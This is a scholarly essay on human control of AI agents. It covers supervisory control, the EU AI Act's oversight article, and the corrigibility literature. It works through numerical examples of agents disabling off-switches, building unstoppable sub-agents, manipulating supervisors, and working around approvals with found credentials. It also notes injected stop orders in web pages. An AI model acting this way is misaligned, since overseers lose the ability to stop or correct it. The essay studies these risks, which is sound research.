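Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven want tracking to be demonstrable and verifiable, but no one can directly observe what a system would have done in other circumstances. A tester can, however, rerun software with one thing changed, which isn't possible with a person. She could copy the professor's mailbox and have the agent answer the same request 100 times with the manuscript marked confidential and 100 times with it marked as published. Suppose the agent forwards the manuscript in 3 of the first hundred runs and 60 of the second. It plainly responds to confidentiality, but at five such requests a week it would still leak something about every seven weeks. That rate might be tolerable for lab drafts but would be unacceptable for a whistleblower's name.

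The husky problem also applies to these tests. An agent might withhold the manuscript only because the file name contains "draft". It would then pass every test that used such a file name, but leak the finished version. Testers can vary the cases, but only in ways they think of. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio treat tracking as a matter of degree, which fits this evidence better than classifying an agent as controlled or uncontrolled.

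Testing the software alone is not enough either. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the example of a fuel gauge that always reads 10% too high. It works for a crew who know about the error but not for a new crew who don't. A deployer could therefore make an agent worse at tracking human reasons by replacing the one employee who knew how it tends to behave.

### An agent with good values of its own

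Suppose a developer trains an email agent to keep every secret, whatever its user wants. The professor is discreet too, so she never notices a difference between its behaviour and her wishes. Changing her reasons would test whether she controls the agent. If the co-authors agree to release the manuscript and the agent still refuses to send it, its earlier behaviour matched her wishes only by coincidence. She is more like a passenger than Fischer's driver, whose own steering turned the car.

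The agent may still track the developer's reasons, which the definition allows. But an agent whose good values matched no particular person's reasons, and would not change if those reasons did, would be outside human control however well it behaved. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven also accept that a controlled system can serve bad ends, so they treat whether a system is under human control and whether it behaves well as separate questions.

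Daniel Dennett's definition of control gives a similar answer. In *Elbow Room* (1984), he proposed that A controls B if A can drive B into whichever state in B's normal range A wants. The professor can't get the discreet agent to send the manuscript, so in that respect she doesn't control it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists Dennett among those who explain free will by responsiveness to reasons, but his definition of control depends on what the controller can bring about. He would therefore disagree with Mecacci and Santoni de Sio about John's car. Although lawmakers had shaped what the car did, none of them could have made it drive on that night, so none of them controlled it. The Tesla driver had control in Dennett's sense for as long as he could have taken the wheel, although he died without doing so.

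An agent that changes its user's mind is a harder case. According to the encyclopedia, Derk Pereboom and Alfred Mele raise a related objection to Fischer, that a person's mind could respond to reasons in the required way only because someone else manipulated it into doing so. Suppose the email agent persuades the professor that confidentiality hardly matters in her field, and then forwards the manuscript. The agent is now responding to her reasons, and she may understand it and accept the blame. Neither tracking nor tracing, as worded, depends on where her reasons came from. This looks like a serious gap for agents that talk to their supervisors all day.

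### When nobody understands the model

The tracing condition concerns what a system can do and what effects it may have, not its inner workings. Tracing may therefore still be possible for a large language model, even though nobody can fully explain why it produces a given output. A rider can understand that a horse bolts when frightened without knowing anything about its brain. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven propose training users to improve tracing, and they hold that designers must make it possible for users to check what a system will let them do.

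Even this is hard to satisfy with a general-purpose agent, because what it can do depends on what it can access. Crane answered for the PocketOS deletion, but Railway knew what its tokens could do, a split much like the one between the commanders and the programmers. A defender of tracing could reply that Crane was "in the position to understand", since he could have investigated the token before using it. If being able to find out is enough, tracing is easy to satisfy and doesn't ensure that anyone knew of the danger. If it isn't enough, many agents now in use probably fail the tracing condition.

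Ezio Di Nucci would worry less about how much the person understands. In 2014 he and Santoni de Sio argued that human control over actions can extend through machines. His book *The Control Paradox* (2020) argues that people often delegate a task to technology to gain control over the result, but give up direct control over how the task is done. On this view, the professor gave up control of each reply to get better control of her correspondence as a whole. Letting the agent write her emails did not by itself make her lose control; the problem was that she got a worse result. Understanding the model would matter only as far as it helped her judge whether to delegate. But she can't judge that if she never hears about the leak, so delegated control still requires some way for her to learn of bad results.

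In *A new control problem?*, Nyholm (2022) doubts an assumption that all these accounts share, that more control is always better. He asks when complete control over robots and AI is clearly good and when there is something wrong with wanting it. Self-control is a virtue, but wanting complete control over another person is not. If a coding agent is just an extension of its user's own decisions, as Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven suggest, controlling it is more like self-control and raises little concern. Nyholm's doubts are about robots that closely resemble people. Making such a robot respond perfectly to its owner's reasons would satisfy the tracking condition, but he thinks it could represent something bad because it would look like owning a person.

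## Control as watching and being able to step in

The professor's email agent could satisfy the tracking condition while she slept, because tracking depends on how the agent would respond to her reasons. Engineers who design cockpits and control rooms consider a person in control of an automatic system if they can see what it is doing, understand it, and stop or change it in time. Under this definition, the professor would have to be awake to be in control. Most rules on human oversight of AI, including the European Union's AI Act, adopt some version of it.

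### Sheridan's supervisor

Thomas Sheridan, an engineer at MIT, and his colleague William Ferrell developed the idea of supervisory control in the 1960s for robots that people operate from far away. Someone steering a robot arm on the Moon by radio waits more than two seconds to see the result of each movement, too long to catch a rock slipping out of the gripper. Under supervisory control, the person tells a computer on the Moon what to pick up, and the computer controls the gripper.

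*Supervisory control* quotes Sheridan's strict definition of the term, in which human operators are "intermittently programming and continually receiving information from a computer" that runs the control loop itself. A control loop measures a result, compares it with a target and makes a correction, as a thermostat does. *Telerobotics* (2016) places supervisory control at one end of a spectrum and direct control, where the user moves the robot without automatic help, at the other.

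The supervisor gives directives and gets summaries back, much like a manager of human staff. *Human Supervisory Control of Automation*, which summarises Sheridan's later account, lists five steps: planning, teaching, monitoring, intervening and learning. With a coding agent, the supervisor plans by deciding which task to hand over, and teaches by writing instructions and setting permissions. She monitors the agent's output, intervenes if something looks wrong, and learns by changing the set-up for next time.

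Oversight rules focus on monitoring and intervening, but the supervisor Sheridan describes does much of her work before and after the run. The worst mistake at PocketOS happened during planning, when nobody checked which credentials the agent could find.

### Levels of automation

In 1978 Sheridan and William Verplank published a ten-level scale of automation. At level 1 the person does everything. At levels 2 to 4 the computer offers options, then narrows them down, then recommends one. The higher levels differ in what the computer may do without the person:

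- Level 5: it acts if the person approves.
- Level 6: it gives the person a limited time to veto, then acts.
- Level 7: it acts, then reports.
- Level 8: it acts, and reports only if the person asks.
- Level 9: it acts, and reports only if it decides to.
- Level 10: it acts and ignores the person.

Level 5 has a human in the loop. Levels 6 and 7 have a human on the loop, who watches and can step in. The difference matters most when the supervisor isn't paying attention. If she leaves her desk, a level 5 system waits for her approval, while a level 6 system goes ahead unless she objects. Level 5 no longer protects her if she stays at her desk but approves everything by reflex. At level 8 the system reports to her only when she asks, so she has to suspect a problem before she can learn of it.

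A system can also be at different levels for different functions. In 2000 Sheridan, Raja Parasuraman and Christopher Wickens divided these functions into gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A deployer might let a coding agent search files freely but require approval before it runs a command. Searching files can be risky too, though. The PocketOS agent found its token in a file, and few people would think to require approval for reading one.

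### Four conditions for effective oversight

A person can have a working stop button and still be useless as a supervisor. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, take the main purpose of oversight to be reducing risk, and ask what a person needs in order to do that reliably. They propose four conditions:

- Causal power: she can make a real difference to the system or its effects.
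- Epistemic access: she knows enough about the situation, including which action would help.
- Self-control: she can choose any of the actions open to her and follow through.
- Fitting intentions: she wants to reduce the risk, with due regard for other people's interests.

An overseer is effective if and only if she meets all four conditions to a degree that suits the context. A factory robot may need a stop button, whereas the overseer of a tool that recommends university applicants may only need to be able to disregard its recommendations and report problems.

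Suppose a company uses an agent to read job applicants' CVs, rank the candidates and email rejections, and a recruiter called Maya supervises it. She could meet any three of the conditions and fail the fourth.

If the agent sends each rejection as soon as it has ranked the candidate, Maya can correct the ranking only after the candidate has been rejected. Sterz and colleagues call this kind of option a pseudo-option, and give the example of a stop button that doesn't work. If the emails wait for her but she sees only names and scores, she can't tell that the agent marks people down for career breaks, so she lacks epistemic access. If she sees everything but the agent makes no mistakes for weeks, the job may become so dull that anyone's mind would wander, which Sterz and colleagues count as a loss of self-control.

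In the last case Maya has the power, the knowledge and the attention, but does not want to use them. Her bonus may depend on filling posts quickly. Or the company may make her write a report whenever she overrules the agent, so she lets doubtful rejections through to avoid the paperwork. The company could fix the problems in the first two cases by delaying the emails and showing her the reasons for each score, but no interface will reliably fix her intentions. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) says that designers may not be able to stop people with ill intentions, though more satisfying work might help.

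The conditions can also affect each other. *Don't blame me* (2026) describes an experiment in which overseers without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable than those with one, and saw a weaker link between themselves and a drone crash. These findings don't show how well overseers perform, but a person who thinks nothing depends on her has little reason to keep watching.

Sterz and colleagues hold that the first three conditions together make a person morally responsible, and that effective oversight is therefore moral responsibility plus fitting intentions. An overseer needs more than Fischer required for responsibility. The driver in Fischer's example of the faulty car would be useless as its safety supervisor, because he couldn't have steered it away from anything.

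### Article 14, clause by clause

Article 14 of the AI Act (consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page) legally requires this kind of control for AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk. Paragraph 1 requires developers, whom the Act calls "providers", to design these systems so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use. The aim, stated in paragraph 2, is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, including risks from reasonably foreseeable misuse.

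Under paragraph 3, oversight must match the system's risks, autonomy and context of use. The developer can build measures into the system where this is technically feasible, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or both.

Paragraph 4 lists what the overseer must be able to do, "as appropriate and proportionate". For Maya, the five points would mean the following:

- (a) She can understand what the screening agent is and isn't capable of, and monitor it for anomalies.
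- (b) She can stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output.
- (c) She can interpret the output correctly. For example, she knows whether a score of 70 describes the candidate or the agent's confidence.
- (d) She can decide not to use the agent in a particular case, or can disregard, override or reverse its output.
- (e) She can intervene, or halt the agent "in a safe state" with a stop button or something similar.

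Paragraph 5 adds a rule for remote biometric identification, such as picking a face out of a crowd. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it. EU or national lawmakers can lift this requirement for police, migration, border and asylum uses if they consider it disproportionate.

Points (a) and (c) are about knowledge, (d) and (e) are about power, and (b) partly covers self-control. None is about intentions, so a recruiter who dislikes older applicants could have all five abilities.

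Article 26 requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The deployer must also monitor the system according to the developer's instructions and suspend it if certain risks arise. According to AAIF, an industry foundation for AI agents, deployers must generally keep the logs they control for at least six months.

Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, find a gap between the two articles. The developer must specify oversight measures, but the Act does not clearly oblige the deployer to carry them out. Deployers must follow the instructions for use, and that duty seems to cover a simple instruction such as holding every rejection for a day. Gardhouse and colleagues doubt that it covers complex oversight arrangements, which agents probably need.

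They also think paragraph 4 assumes too much, namely that people can follow an agent's behaviour in real time and that someone can halt or reverse it. They argue, for example, that designers must specify in advance what triggers a kill switch, while agents run into situations nobody foresaw. This is a good objection to automatic switches, but a weaker one to Article 14's button, which a person can press for any reason. The "safe state" requirement seems harder to meet. If Maya stops an agent halfway through moving applicants' records between two databases, she may leave both wrong.

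Paragraph 1 may require more than giving people a chance to react. Baum and colleagues argue that if human reaction during use is not effective enough for agents, developers must also design for oversight that begins before the agent acts.

### When it applies, and to which agents

No company has to comply with Article 14 yet. It was due to take effect on 2 August 2026 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include recruitment and education. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, and postponed that date to 2 December 2027. For AI in products that EU safety law already regulates, Article 14 will apply from 2 August 2028.

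One reason for the delay was that the European standards bodies had missed two deadlines for the technical standards that developers can follow to comply. According to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025), last updated in October 2026, the bodies had published only one standard by then, on quality management, so developers are still waiting for the one on human oversight.

It is less clear whether Article 14 will apply to general agents. The Act does not define "agent". The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* says that agents count as AI systems, but calls the Commission's thinking about them "only preliminary". Article 14 covers only high-risk agents, and for most agents that classification depends on their purpose. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) classifies an agent that screens CVs as high-risk. It does not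 list ordinary coding agents as high-risk, so an agent like the one that deleted PocketOS's data would probably fall outside Article 14.

A general-purpose agent might both write code and screen CVs. Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), such a system counts as high-risk if its developer presents it as broadly useful and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses. Excluding those uses in the terms of service isn't enough if the marketing promotes them. The law firm Arthur Cox points out that adding a human approver doesn't avoid this classification either, because human involvement does not change what the system is for.

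If that reading stands, Article 14 will apply to many general agents. The guidelines are not binding, however, and the EU's Court of Justice has final authority over how the law is interpreted. Developers could still avoid Article 14 by clearly limiting what their products are for. A deployer that then turned a coding agent into a CV screener would take on the developer's duties.

### Five roles for the user

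Developers have built this kind of control into agents without waiting for Article 14. Approval prompts hold an action until the user agrees to it, and a pause button stops the agent between steps. Activity logs record what the agent did, and rollback restores an earlier state. Rollback is usually the most limited of these controls. A coding tool may be able to restore files on a user's computer, but it can't unsend an email or recover data that another company has deleted.

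How useful these controls are depends on the role they leave the user. In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Kevin Feng and colleagues describe how an agent would handle the same request, for a report on generative AI use in the United States, under each of their five user roles.

| User's role | What the agent does | How the user can step in | Is the user in control, on the engineers' definition? |
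|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | Helps when asked | Directs the whole job and approves any suggestion | Yes |
| Collaborator | Shares the planning and the work | Edits the plan, or takes over the agent's part at any time | Yes |
| Consultant | Leads the work and asks for advice | Pauses it, requests changes or has it redo steps, but may be unable to take over | Yes, if the user can follow the work |
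| Approver | Asks only when it is stuck or needs a sign-off | Approves or refuses | Only for actions that trigger a request |
| Observer | Decides everything and works around obstacles | Reads the logs and can use an emergency off-switch | No, apart from the power to stop everything |

The definition begins to fail when the user acts as an approver. Before the agent starts the report, the user can list the actions that need approval, such as logging in to a website. The agent then chooses the sources and datasets itself, and the user has no say in any choice that isn't on the list. Someone also has to decide which actions are consequential enough to list, which Feng and colleagues regard as an open problem.

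The PocketOS deletion shows how an agent can bypass an approver. When the user is an approver, the agent is supposed to ask for any credential the user has not shared. The PocketOS agent did not need to ask because it had already found one. It worked around the obstacle itself, as an agent would if the user were only an observer.

The observer level no longer meets the definition. Sterz and colleagues say that a mere observer cannot be an effective overseer. The observer in Feng's scheme has slightly more power because she has an off-switch, but she can't correct a mistake without ending the whole job. The switch is also useless for a deletion she first reads about in the log. Being unable to steer matters little in a closed environment, such as a simulation, where the agent's actions can't affect the outside world, and Feng and colleagues suggest that agents at this level may be justified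 there.

### Control without trust

The best argument for the engineers' view is that the supervisor does not have to trust the agent's motives. All four of Sterz and colleagues' conditions describe the supervisor rather than what the agent is trying to do. If Maya can see an unfair rejection and block it, the applicant is safe whether the agent misread the CV, was hijacked by an outsider, or was pursuing its own aim. Similarly, a bank that requires two signatures on a large payment doesn't have to decide whether the first clerk is honest.

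This kind of control is also easier to test than tracking. The company can press the stop button and time how long the agent takes to halt. It can slip a few plainly unfair rejections into Maya's queue and count how many she catches.

The argument holds only if the agent can't tamper with the log or the switch, and an agent that resists being stopped would try to. Approval prompts have a further weakness, because the agent may write the request that the supervisor reads. Feng and colleagues warn that an agent whose objective conflicts with its user's could gradually persuade an inattentive user to approve risky actions. The EU's voluntary code of practice for the most capable models lists the ability to evade human oversight as a source of risk, but Gardhouse and colleagues find little in it about emergency stops or other ways to control such an agent.

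They also point out that oversight can take so much effort that it defeats the purpose of using an agent, which is to get work done without constant attention. If Maya reads every CV as carefully as she did before the company bought the agent, she will probably catch its mistakes, but she won't save any time.

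## Control as an agent that accepts correction

The stop button that the AI Act requires does not help Maya if her screening agent can tamper with it or talk her out of pressing it. Researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what people intend, therefore hold that a person controls an agent to the extent that it lets its overseers stop, correct or change it. They call this disposition corrigibility.

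### Fetching the coffee

An agent can have a reason to avoid shutdown without fearing death. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) illustrates this with a phrase from co-author Stuart Russell: "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". Suppose a robot always delivers the coffee if it stays on, but there is a 5% chance that somebody will switch it off on the way. Disabling the switch raises the chance of delivery from 95% to 100%. If the robot's only goal is to deliver the coffee, it should disable the switch.

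The same reasoning applies to changes in the goal. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) considers an agent whose programmers gave it the wrong goal by mistake and now want to replace that goal. Even if the agent understands exactly what they meant, it is more likely to achieve its present goal if it keeps it, so it has a reason to prevent the change or to make the programmers think they don't need one.

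Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, thinks this argument assumes too much about what agents will care about. An agent may have several goals, including respect for people's wishes. Thorstad's dog would rather eat the disgusting things it picks up on walks, but it drops them when he asks. Similarly, an agent could prefer to keep working until someone asks it to stop, and then prefer to stop. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) raises a related objection to theorems about agents that avoid shutdown. How an agent would behave under most rearrangements of its values tells us little about how it will behave with its actual values.

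These are good objections to the claim that every capable agent will resist, but they are less help to a supervisor because she can't see which goals her agent has learned. Thornley (2025) points out in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* that developers may reward the wrong behaviour, an agent may learn the wrong lesson even from the right rewards, and nobody can reliably check which lesson it learned. Researchers working on corrigibility try to keep the agent stoppable even if it has learned the wrong goals and nobody can tell.

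### More than obeying a stop order

Soares and colleagues define a corrigible agent by four kinds of behaviour:

- It tolerates, and preferably assists, its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off.
- It does not try to manipulate or deceive them.
- It tends to repair safety measures that break, or at least reports the breakage.
- It preserves their ability to correct or stop it, even as it changes itself or creates other agents.

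A coding agent could obey every stop order and still fail the other three requirements. It might notice that its activity log had stopped recording and carry on without telling anyone. Or it might start helper agents and leave them running when it shut down on request.

It is better to design an agent that has no reason to deceive its programmers than to penalise it for each kind of bad behaviour. Soares and colleagues reject penalties because an agent that still has a reason to deceive will look for deceptions that the penalties don't cover. They compare this approach to fixing a toaster that burns bread by adding a refrigerating element.

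### Compensating the agent for shutdown

Soares and colleagues try to do this for the simplest kind of correction, a shutdown button. They give the agent two utility functions, which are rules that score outcomes. U<sub>N</sub> scores its normal work, and U<sub>S</sub> rewards it for shutting down. The agent uses U<sub>N</sub> unless somebody presses the button, in which case it uses U<sub>S</sub>.

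The reward for shutting down is hard to set. Suppose the agent expects to score 100 from its work. If shutting down when someone presses the button scores 50, the agent gains by keeping people away from the button. If shutting down scores 150, the agent gains by getting someone to press the button, perhaps by behaving alarmingly. Only a reward of exactly 100 removes both incentives, and the right figure changes whenever the work goes better or worse than expected.

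Stuart Armstrong's technique of utility indifference adjusts the reward automatically. If the agent takes action a and somebody then presses the button, the agent scores U<sub>S</sub> plus a correction:

f(a) = E[U<sub>N</sub> | no press, a] − E[U<sub>S</sub> | press, a]

E stands for expected value. The first term gives the agent the score it would have expected without a press, and the second cancels the score it expects from shutting down. The agent therefore expects the same score whether or not somebody presses the button, so it won't give up anything to make either outcome more likely. Once somebody has pressed the button, the correction is fixed, and the agent can only raise its score by shutting down properly.

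This meets part of the definition, but Soares and colleagues found two failures. The first is that the agent may build other machines that nobody can stop. Suppose it is writing software to run heavy machinery on a building site. Software that ignores the shutdown button would normally score 101, and software that obeys it would score 100, because it takes slightly longer to write. If somebody pressed the button and the machines kept going, U<sub>S</sub> might be −1,000. But the correction would then be 1,101, which brings the total back to 101. The agent therefore chooses the software that ignores the button, because it scores one point more.

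The other failure is that an agent may arrange for its button to be pressed after bad luck. For example, an agent that scores 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails has an expected score of 5 if it just watches the toss. It could instead build a small arm that presses its button whenever the coin lands tails. The button would then stay unpressed only after heads, so the expected score without a press would be 10, and the correction would give the agent 10 after a press as well. The agent therefore builds the arm. An agent that couldn't reach its button might commit itself to doing something destructive after bad luck, so that people would press the button for it.

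*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) examines a simple version of the compensation, calculated only when the agent reaches a point where someone could switch it off. With this version, the agent may still prefer a route that never passes such a point.

Laurent Orseau and Armstrong worked on a related problem, which arises when an agent learns by trial and error. Suppose someone stops a delivery robot each time it heads for a busy road. The robot might learn to make its deliveries when that person isn't around. A learning algorithm is safely interruptible if repeated interruptions don't distort what it learns. *Towards Shutdownable Agents* (Cullen, Garland and colleagues, 2026) gives two examples, Q-learning and a modified version of the SARSA algorithm. Q-learning qualifies because it values each step by the best outcome that could follow, whatever the person made the robot do next.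 *The Veto Variable* (2026) notes that the guarantee covers particular algorithms and holds only in the long run. The guarantee therefore doesn't ensure that an agent already at work will accept the next interruption.

### The off-switch game in numbers

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues do not use compensation. Their agent tries to do what is best for a human but is unsure what that is, so it treats the human's use of the off switch as information about what is best. The agent can act at once, bypassing the switch, or it can propose the action and wait for the human to allow it or switch the agent off. It can also switch itself off, which is worth 0.

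Suppose the action is worth +10 to the human with probability 0.9 and −20 with probability 0.1. The agent can't tell which, but a perfect supervisor can.

- Acting at once is worth 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−20) = 7.
- Waiting for a perfect supervisor is worth 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 = 9, because she stops the action whenever it would do harm.

The agent gains 2 by waiting, so it has a reason to leave the switch working. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that this holds generally. If U is the value of the action, the gain from deferring to a perfect supervisor is the smaller of two quantities:

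E[U | U > 0] × Pr(U > 0) and E[−U | U < 0] × Pr(U < 0)

In this example, the two values are 9 and 2. Neither can be negative, and both are positive whenever the agent is unsure whether the action is good or bad.

Now suppose the supervisor makes the wrong choice with probability e. A good action goes ahead with probability 1 − e, which contributes 9(1 − e). A bad one goes ahead with probability e, which contributes −2e. Waiting is then worth 9 − 11e. That is more than the 7 from acting without waiting only if e is below 2/11, or about 18%. If she is wrong one time in five, waiting is worth 6.8, and an agent that cares only about her interests does better by bypassing her.

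Stopping good actions accounts for 9 of the 11 points lost. If a supervisor never stops a good action but lets every bad one through, waiting is worth exactly 7, so the agent gains nothing by asking her but has no reason to disable the switch either. A nervous supervisor who stops things she doesn't understand does give the agent a reason to disable it.

This result is a problem for anyone supervising a fast agent. As the work becomes harder to follow, the supervisor will probably make more mistakes, which weakens the agent's reason to defer to her just as she needs the off switch more. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accept this implication, and give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, where it would be irresponsible to show the child a big red off switch. In the game, an adult who can't follow an agent's work is in much the same position as the toddler.

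They also model a supervisor who is less likely to be wrong when more is at stake. She would catch most of the disasters, but a person who doesn't understand the work may not know what is at stake.

### Once the agent is sure

The game's best-known weakness is that the agent's deference depends on its being unsure whether the action is good. The table shows how much waiting is worth to an agent that is 90% sure the action is good and to one that is 99% sure.

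| | Agent 90% sure | Agent 99% sure |
|---|---|---|
| Acting at once | 7.0 | 9.7 |
| Waiting, supervisor never wrong | 9.0 | 9.9 |
| Waiting, supervisor wrong 1% of the time | 8.9 | 9.8 |
| Waiting, supervisor wrong 5% of the time | 8.5 | 9.4 |
| Waiting, supervisor wrong 20% of the time | 6.8 | 7.9 |

An agent that is 99% certain defers only if the supervisor is wrong less than about 2% of the time. An agent that is completely certain defers only to a supervisor who never makes a mistake.

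If the agent is right to be so sure, this may be acceptable, because its decisions are better than hers. But the game uses the agent's own estimate of how likely it is to be right. Suppose the agent is 99% sure when it should be 90% sure, and its supervisor is wrong 5% of the time. The agent calculates that acting at once is worth 9.7 and waiting is worth 9.4, so it should act. In fact, acting is worth 7 and waiting is worth about 8.5. An agent that treats a guess as nearly certain, as the PocketOS agent may have done, has almost no reason to ask.

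One reply is to keep the agent uncertain. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) finds that an agent needs some uncertainty to defer to an imperfect human, and concludes that developers should not use models that ignore uncertainty. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues add that an agent could know a person's preferences exactly and still lack a fact that she knows. So the agent may always have something to be uncertain about. But according to *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017), an agent that is too uncertain will defer so often that it is hardly any use.

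Uncertainty may not be enough to make an agent accept correction, either. *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) gives two reasons why an uncertain agent might not defer: it might not value learning, or it might not be sure that the human's response would reveal her actual preferences. Soares and colleagues imagine an agent that must maximise people's inner satisfaction and is unsure what produces it. It would have reason to find out whether opiates or stimulants work better, but would still resist anyone who tried to stop it drugging people, because it has no doubts about the goal itself, which is where the programmers made their mistake. *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019) describes another risk, that an agent learning from people's corrections has an incentive to manipulate them into giving corrections that make its goal easier to achieve.

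### Conditions on the human

Since a bad supervisor can undo deference, a definition of control has to cover her as well as the agent. Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, offer one, which they call shutdown instructability. Their example is a chatbot whose training rewards it for keeping people talking. It might steer the conversation so that the user never asks to stop, or open a new window when she does. They require three things:

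- Obedience: if the human asks the agent to shut down, it does, and so do any agents it has created. Formally, P(S = 0 | do(H = 0)) = 1, where H = 0 is the request and S = 0 is the shutdown. The "do" means that this must hold even in situations where the request would not normally come.
- Vigilance: the human asks for shutdown whenever, given what she knows, she should expect a worse result from letting the agent continue than from stopping it.
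- Caution: the expected result of shutting down is never worse than a neutral level, which they set at 0.

Together, vigilance, obedience and caution guarantee that the human can expect an outcome no worse than neutral. A vigilant human asks the agent to stop whenever continuing would be worse than stopping, and an obedient agent stops. In all other cases, continuing is at least as good as stopping, and caution ensures that stopping is acceptable.

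The human has to be vigilant, but the agent has to ensure that she is, for instance by not deceiving her. Control is therefore a property of the pair, and the same agent could be under one person's control but not another's. A person who knows nothing about what the agent will do can be vigilant by always asking it to shut down, but the more she knows, the less often she has to stop it.

This conflicts with the off-switch game. Carey and Everitt allow the human as many unnecessary stops as she likes, but in the game those are the mistakes most likely to make the agent bypass her. A supervisor who stops a fast agent whenever she loses track of it acts sensibly by their definition, but she may also teach the agent to ignore her if it defers only because her judgment is informative.

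Carey and Everitt contrast their definition with shutdown alignment, where the agent stops whenever it should, whether or not anyone asks. An agent could manipulate its user, work out what she really wants, disobey her and still meet this standard, so she would benefit without being in control. To show the difference, they ask what would happen if her wishes changed and she just wanted the agent to obey. They prove that the agent is obedient and the user vigilant if and only if the agent would never leave her worse off than shutdown would, however her values and behaviour changed, as long as she became no less vigilant. Shutdown alignment doesn't guarantee this.

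Even the stricter definition permits some manipulation. An agent might cure cancer while manipulating people into giving it more computing power, and a vigilant human would let it continue because the result was good overall. The definition also requires constant supervision. Carey and Everitt propose an algorithm that satisfies the definition, but they acknowledge that applying it directly would require knowing the human's true values, and a developer who knew those could simply build an agent to pursue them.

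### Deference that doesn't depend on the supervisor

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) proposes an agent whose deference does not depend on the supervisor's competence. The agent has five separate goals, in order of priority: deferring to the supervisor, keeping the off switch usable, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects and doing the task. The first four are weighted so heavily that no gain on the task can make up for failing at any of them.

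In the numerical example, suppose the agent gets an extra 200 points for waiting and loses 200 for acting at once. If the supervisor is always wrong, waiting is worth −2 and acting is worth 7 before these points are included. The totals are 198 and −193, so the agent still waits. It would also wait if it were completely certain, which answers the objection that an agent stops deferring once it has no doubt.

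An agent that accepts correction also obeys bad instructions. Nayebi proves that corrigibility and benefit to the human are logically independent, since a corrigible agent can do harm and a beneficial one can refuse to stop. The theorem guarantees a benefit only if the human is vigilant and shutdown is safe, and Carey and Everitt require much the same. An agent that always waits for its supervisor's decision may therefore still do harm if the supervisor can't tell when to stop it.

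The proofs apply to an agent that has these goals, and they allow for small errors in learning them. Nayebi regards getting an agent to learn the goals that closely as an ordinary machine-learning problem of getting enough good training data. That seems optimistic, because people wanted an off switch in case an agent learned the wrong goals. Nayebi also proves that no general method can determine whether an agent modified by an attacker will ever violate corrigibility, though a check over a limited period is possible.

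Thornley instead makes the agent care less about when it stops. *The Shutdown Problem* proves that agents meeting some innocent-looking conditions will often try to prevent or cause the pressing of their shutdown button, even when this means giving up something else they value. Such an agent is rarely indifferent between a short run and a long one, and when it is, making the long run slightly better is enough to make it resist shutdown.

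His solution relies on preferences with gaps in them. Someone might prefer mint ice cream with chocolate chips to plain mint, yet choose at random between pistachio and either one. Thornley wants agents to lack a preference between runs of different lengths in the same way, however good or bad the runs are, while having ordinary preferences between runs of the same length. Given some further conditions, he proves that such an agent behaves as if it could not change its chance of shutdown at any moment. It won't sacrifice anything to resist shutdown, even if it cares only about making paperclips.

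The same indifference makes the agent reckless. In Thornley's example, an agent can earn its user $1 honestly or steal $2, and it will earn another $100 if it is still running afterwards. The chance that it will still be running is 99% if it works honestly and 1% if it steals, so honest work is worth $100 on average and theft is worth $3. But theft pays a dollar more whether or not the agent is shut down early, so the agent steals. Thornley replies that any agent short of perfect alignment will sometimes do things people dislike, and that this one will at least let them shut it down. That is little help to a supervisor who notices the theft only after the money has gone.

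Cullen and colleagues have trained agents in this way by giving them less reward for repeatedly choosing runs of the same length. In small grid worlds, the agents collected coins and could press a button that delayed shutdown. A language model faced similar choices described in text. It chose between short and long runs almost at random, scoring 0.96 on a scale where 1 is an even split, and always picked the best coins available for the length it chose.

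Thorstad objects that this measure of usefulness leaves out a loss. If a short run has a coin worth 2 and a long run has one worth 4, the trained agent chooses at random and averages 3, while an ordinary agent would take the 4 every time. The gap grows as the longer run becomes more valuable. Thornley expects real choices to be less clear-cut, because almost any action leaves some chance of an early shutdown and some chance of a late one. The agent would then pursue its goal without choosing at random, but it would still be reckless about shutdown.

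*The Veto Variable* describes a more hopeful view, Paul Christiano's argument that training which rewards deference could make corrigibility stable, so that agents tend to return to it after small errors. It adds that no result yet settles the matter. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) calls corrigibility paradoxical for agents much more capable than people, since such an agent would have to accept limits it could overcome. The agent might accept them because it saw the value of keeping people's trust, but that comes close to assuming it is already aligned.

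### A stop order from the wrong person

An agent that stops for anyone is easy to sabotage. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes a corrigible agent, which defers to legitimate authority, from a submissive one, which follows any instruction, including a malicious one. The difference matters for an agent that reads web pages and email, because a stranger can write "stop work immediately" in a document as easily as its supervisor can give the order. Even a legitimate user may give harmful orders, so Carey and Everitt accept that designers must sometimes limit users' control.

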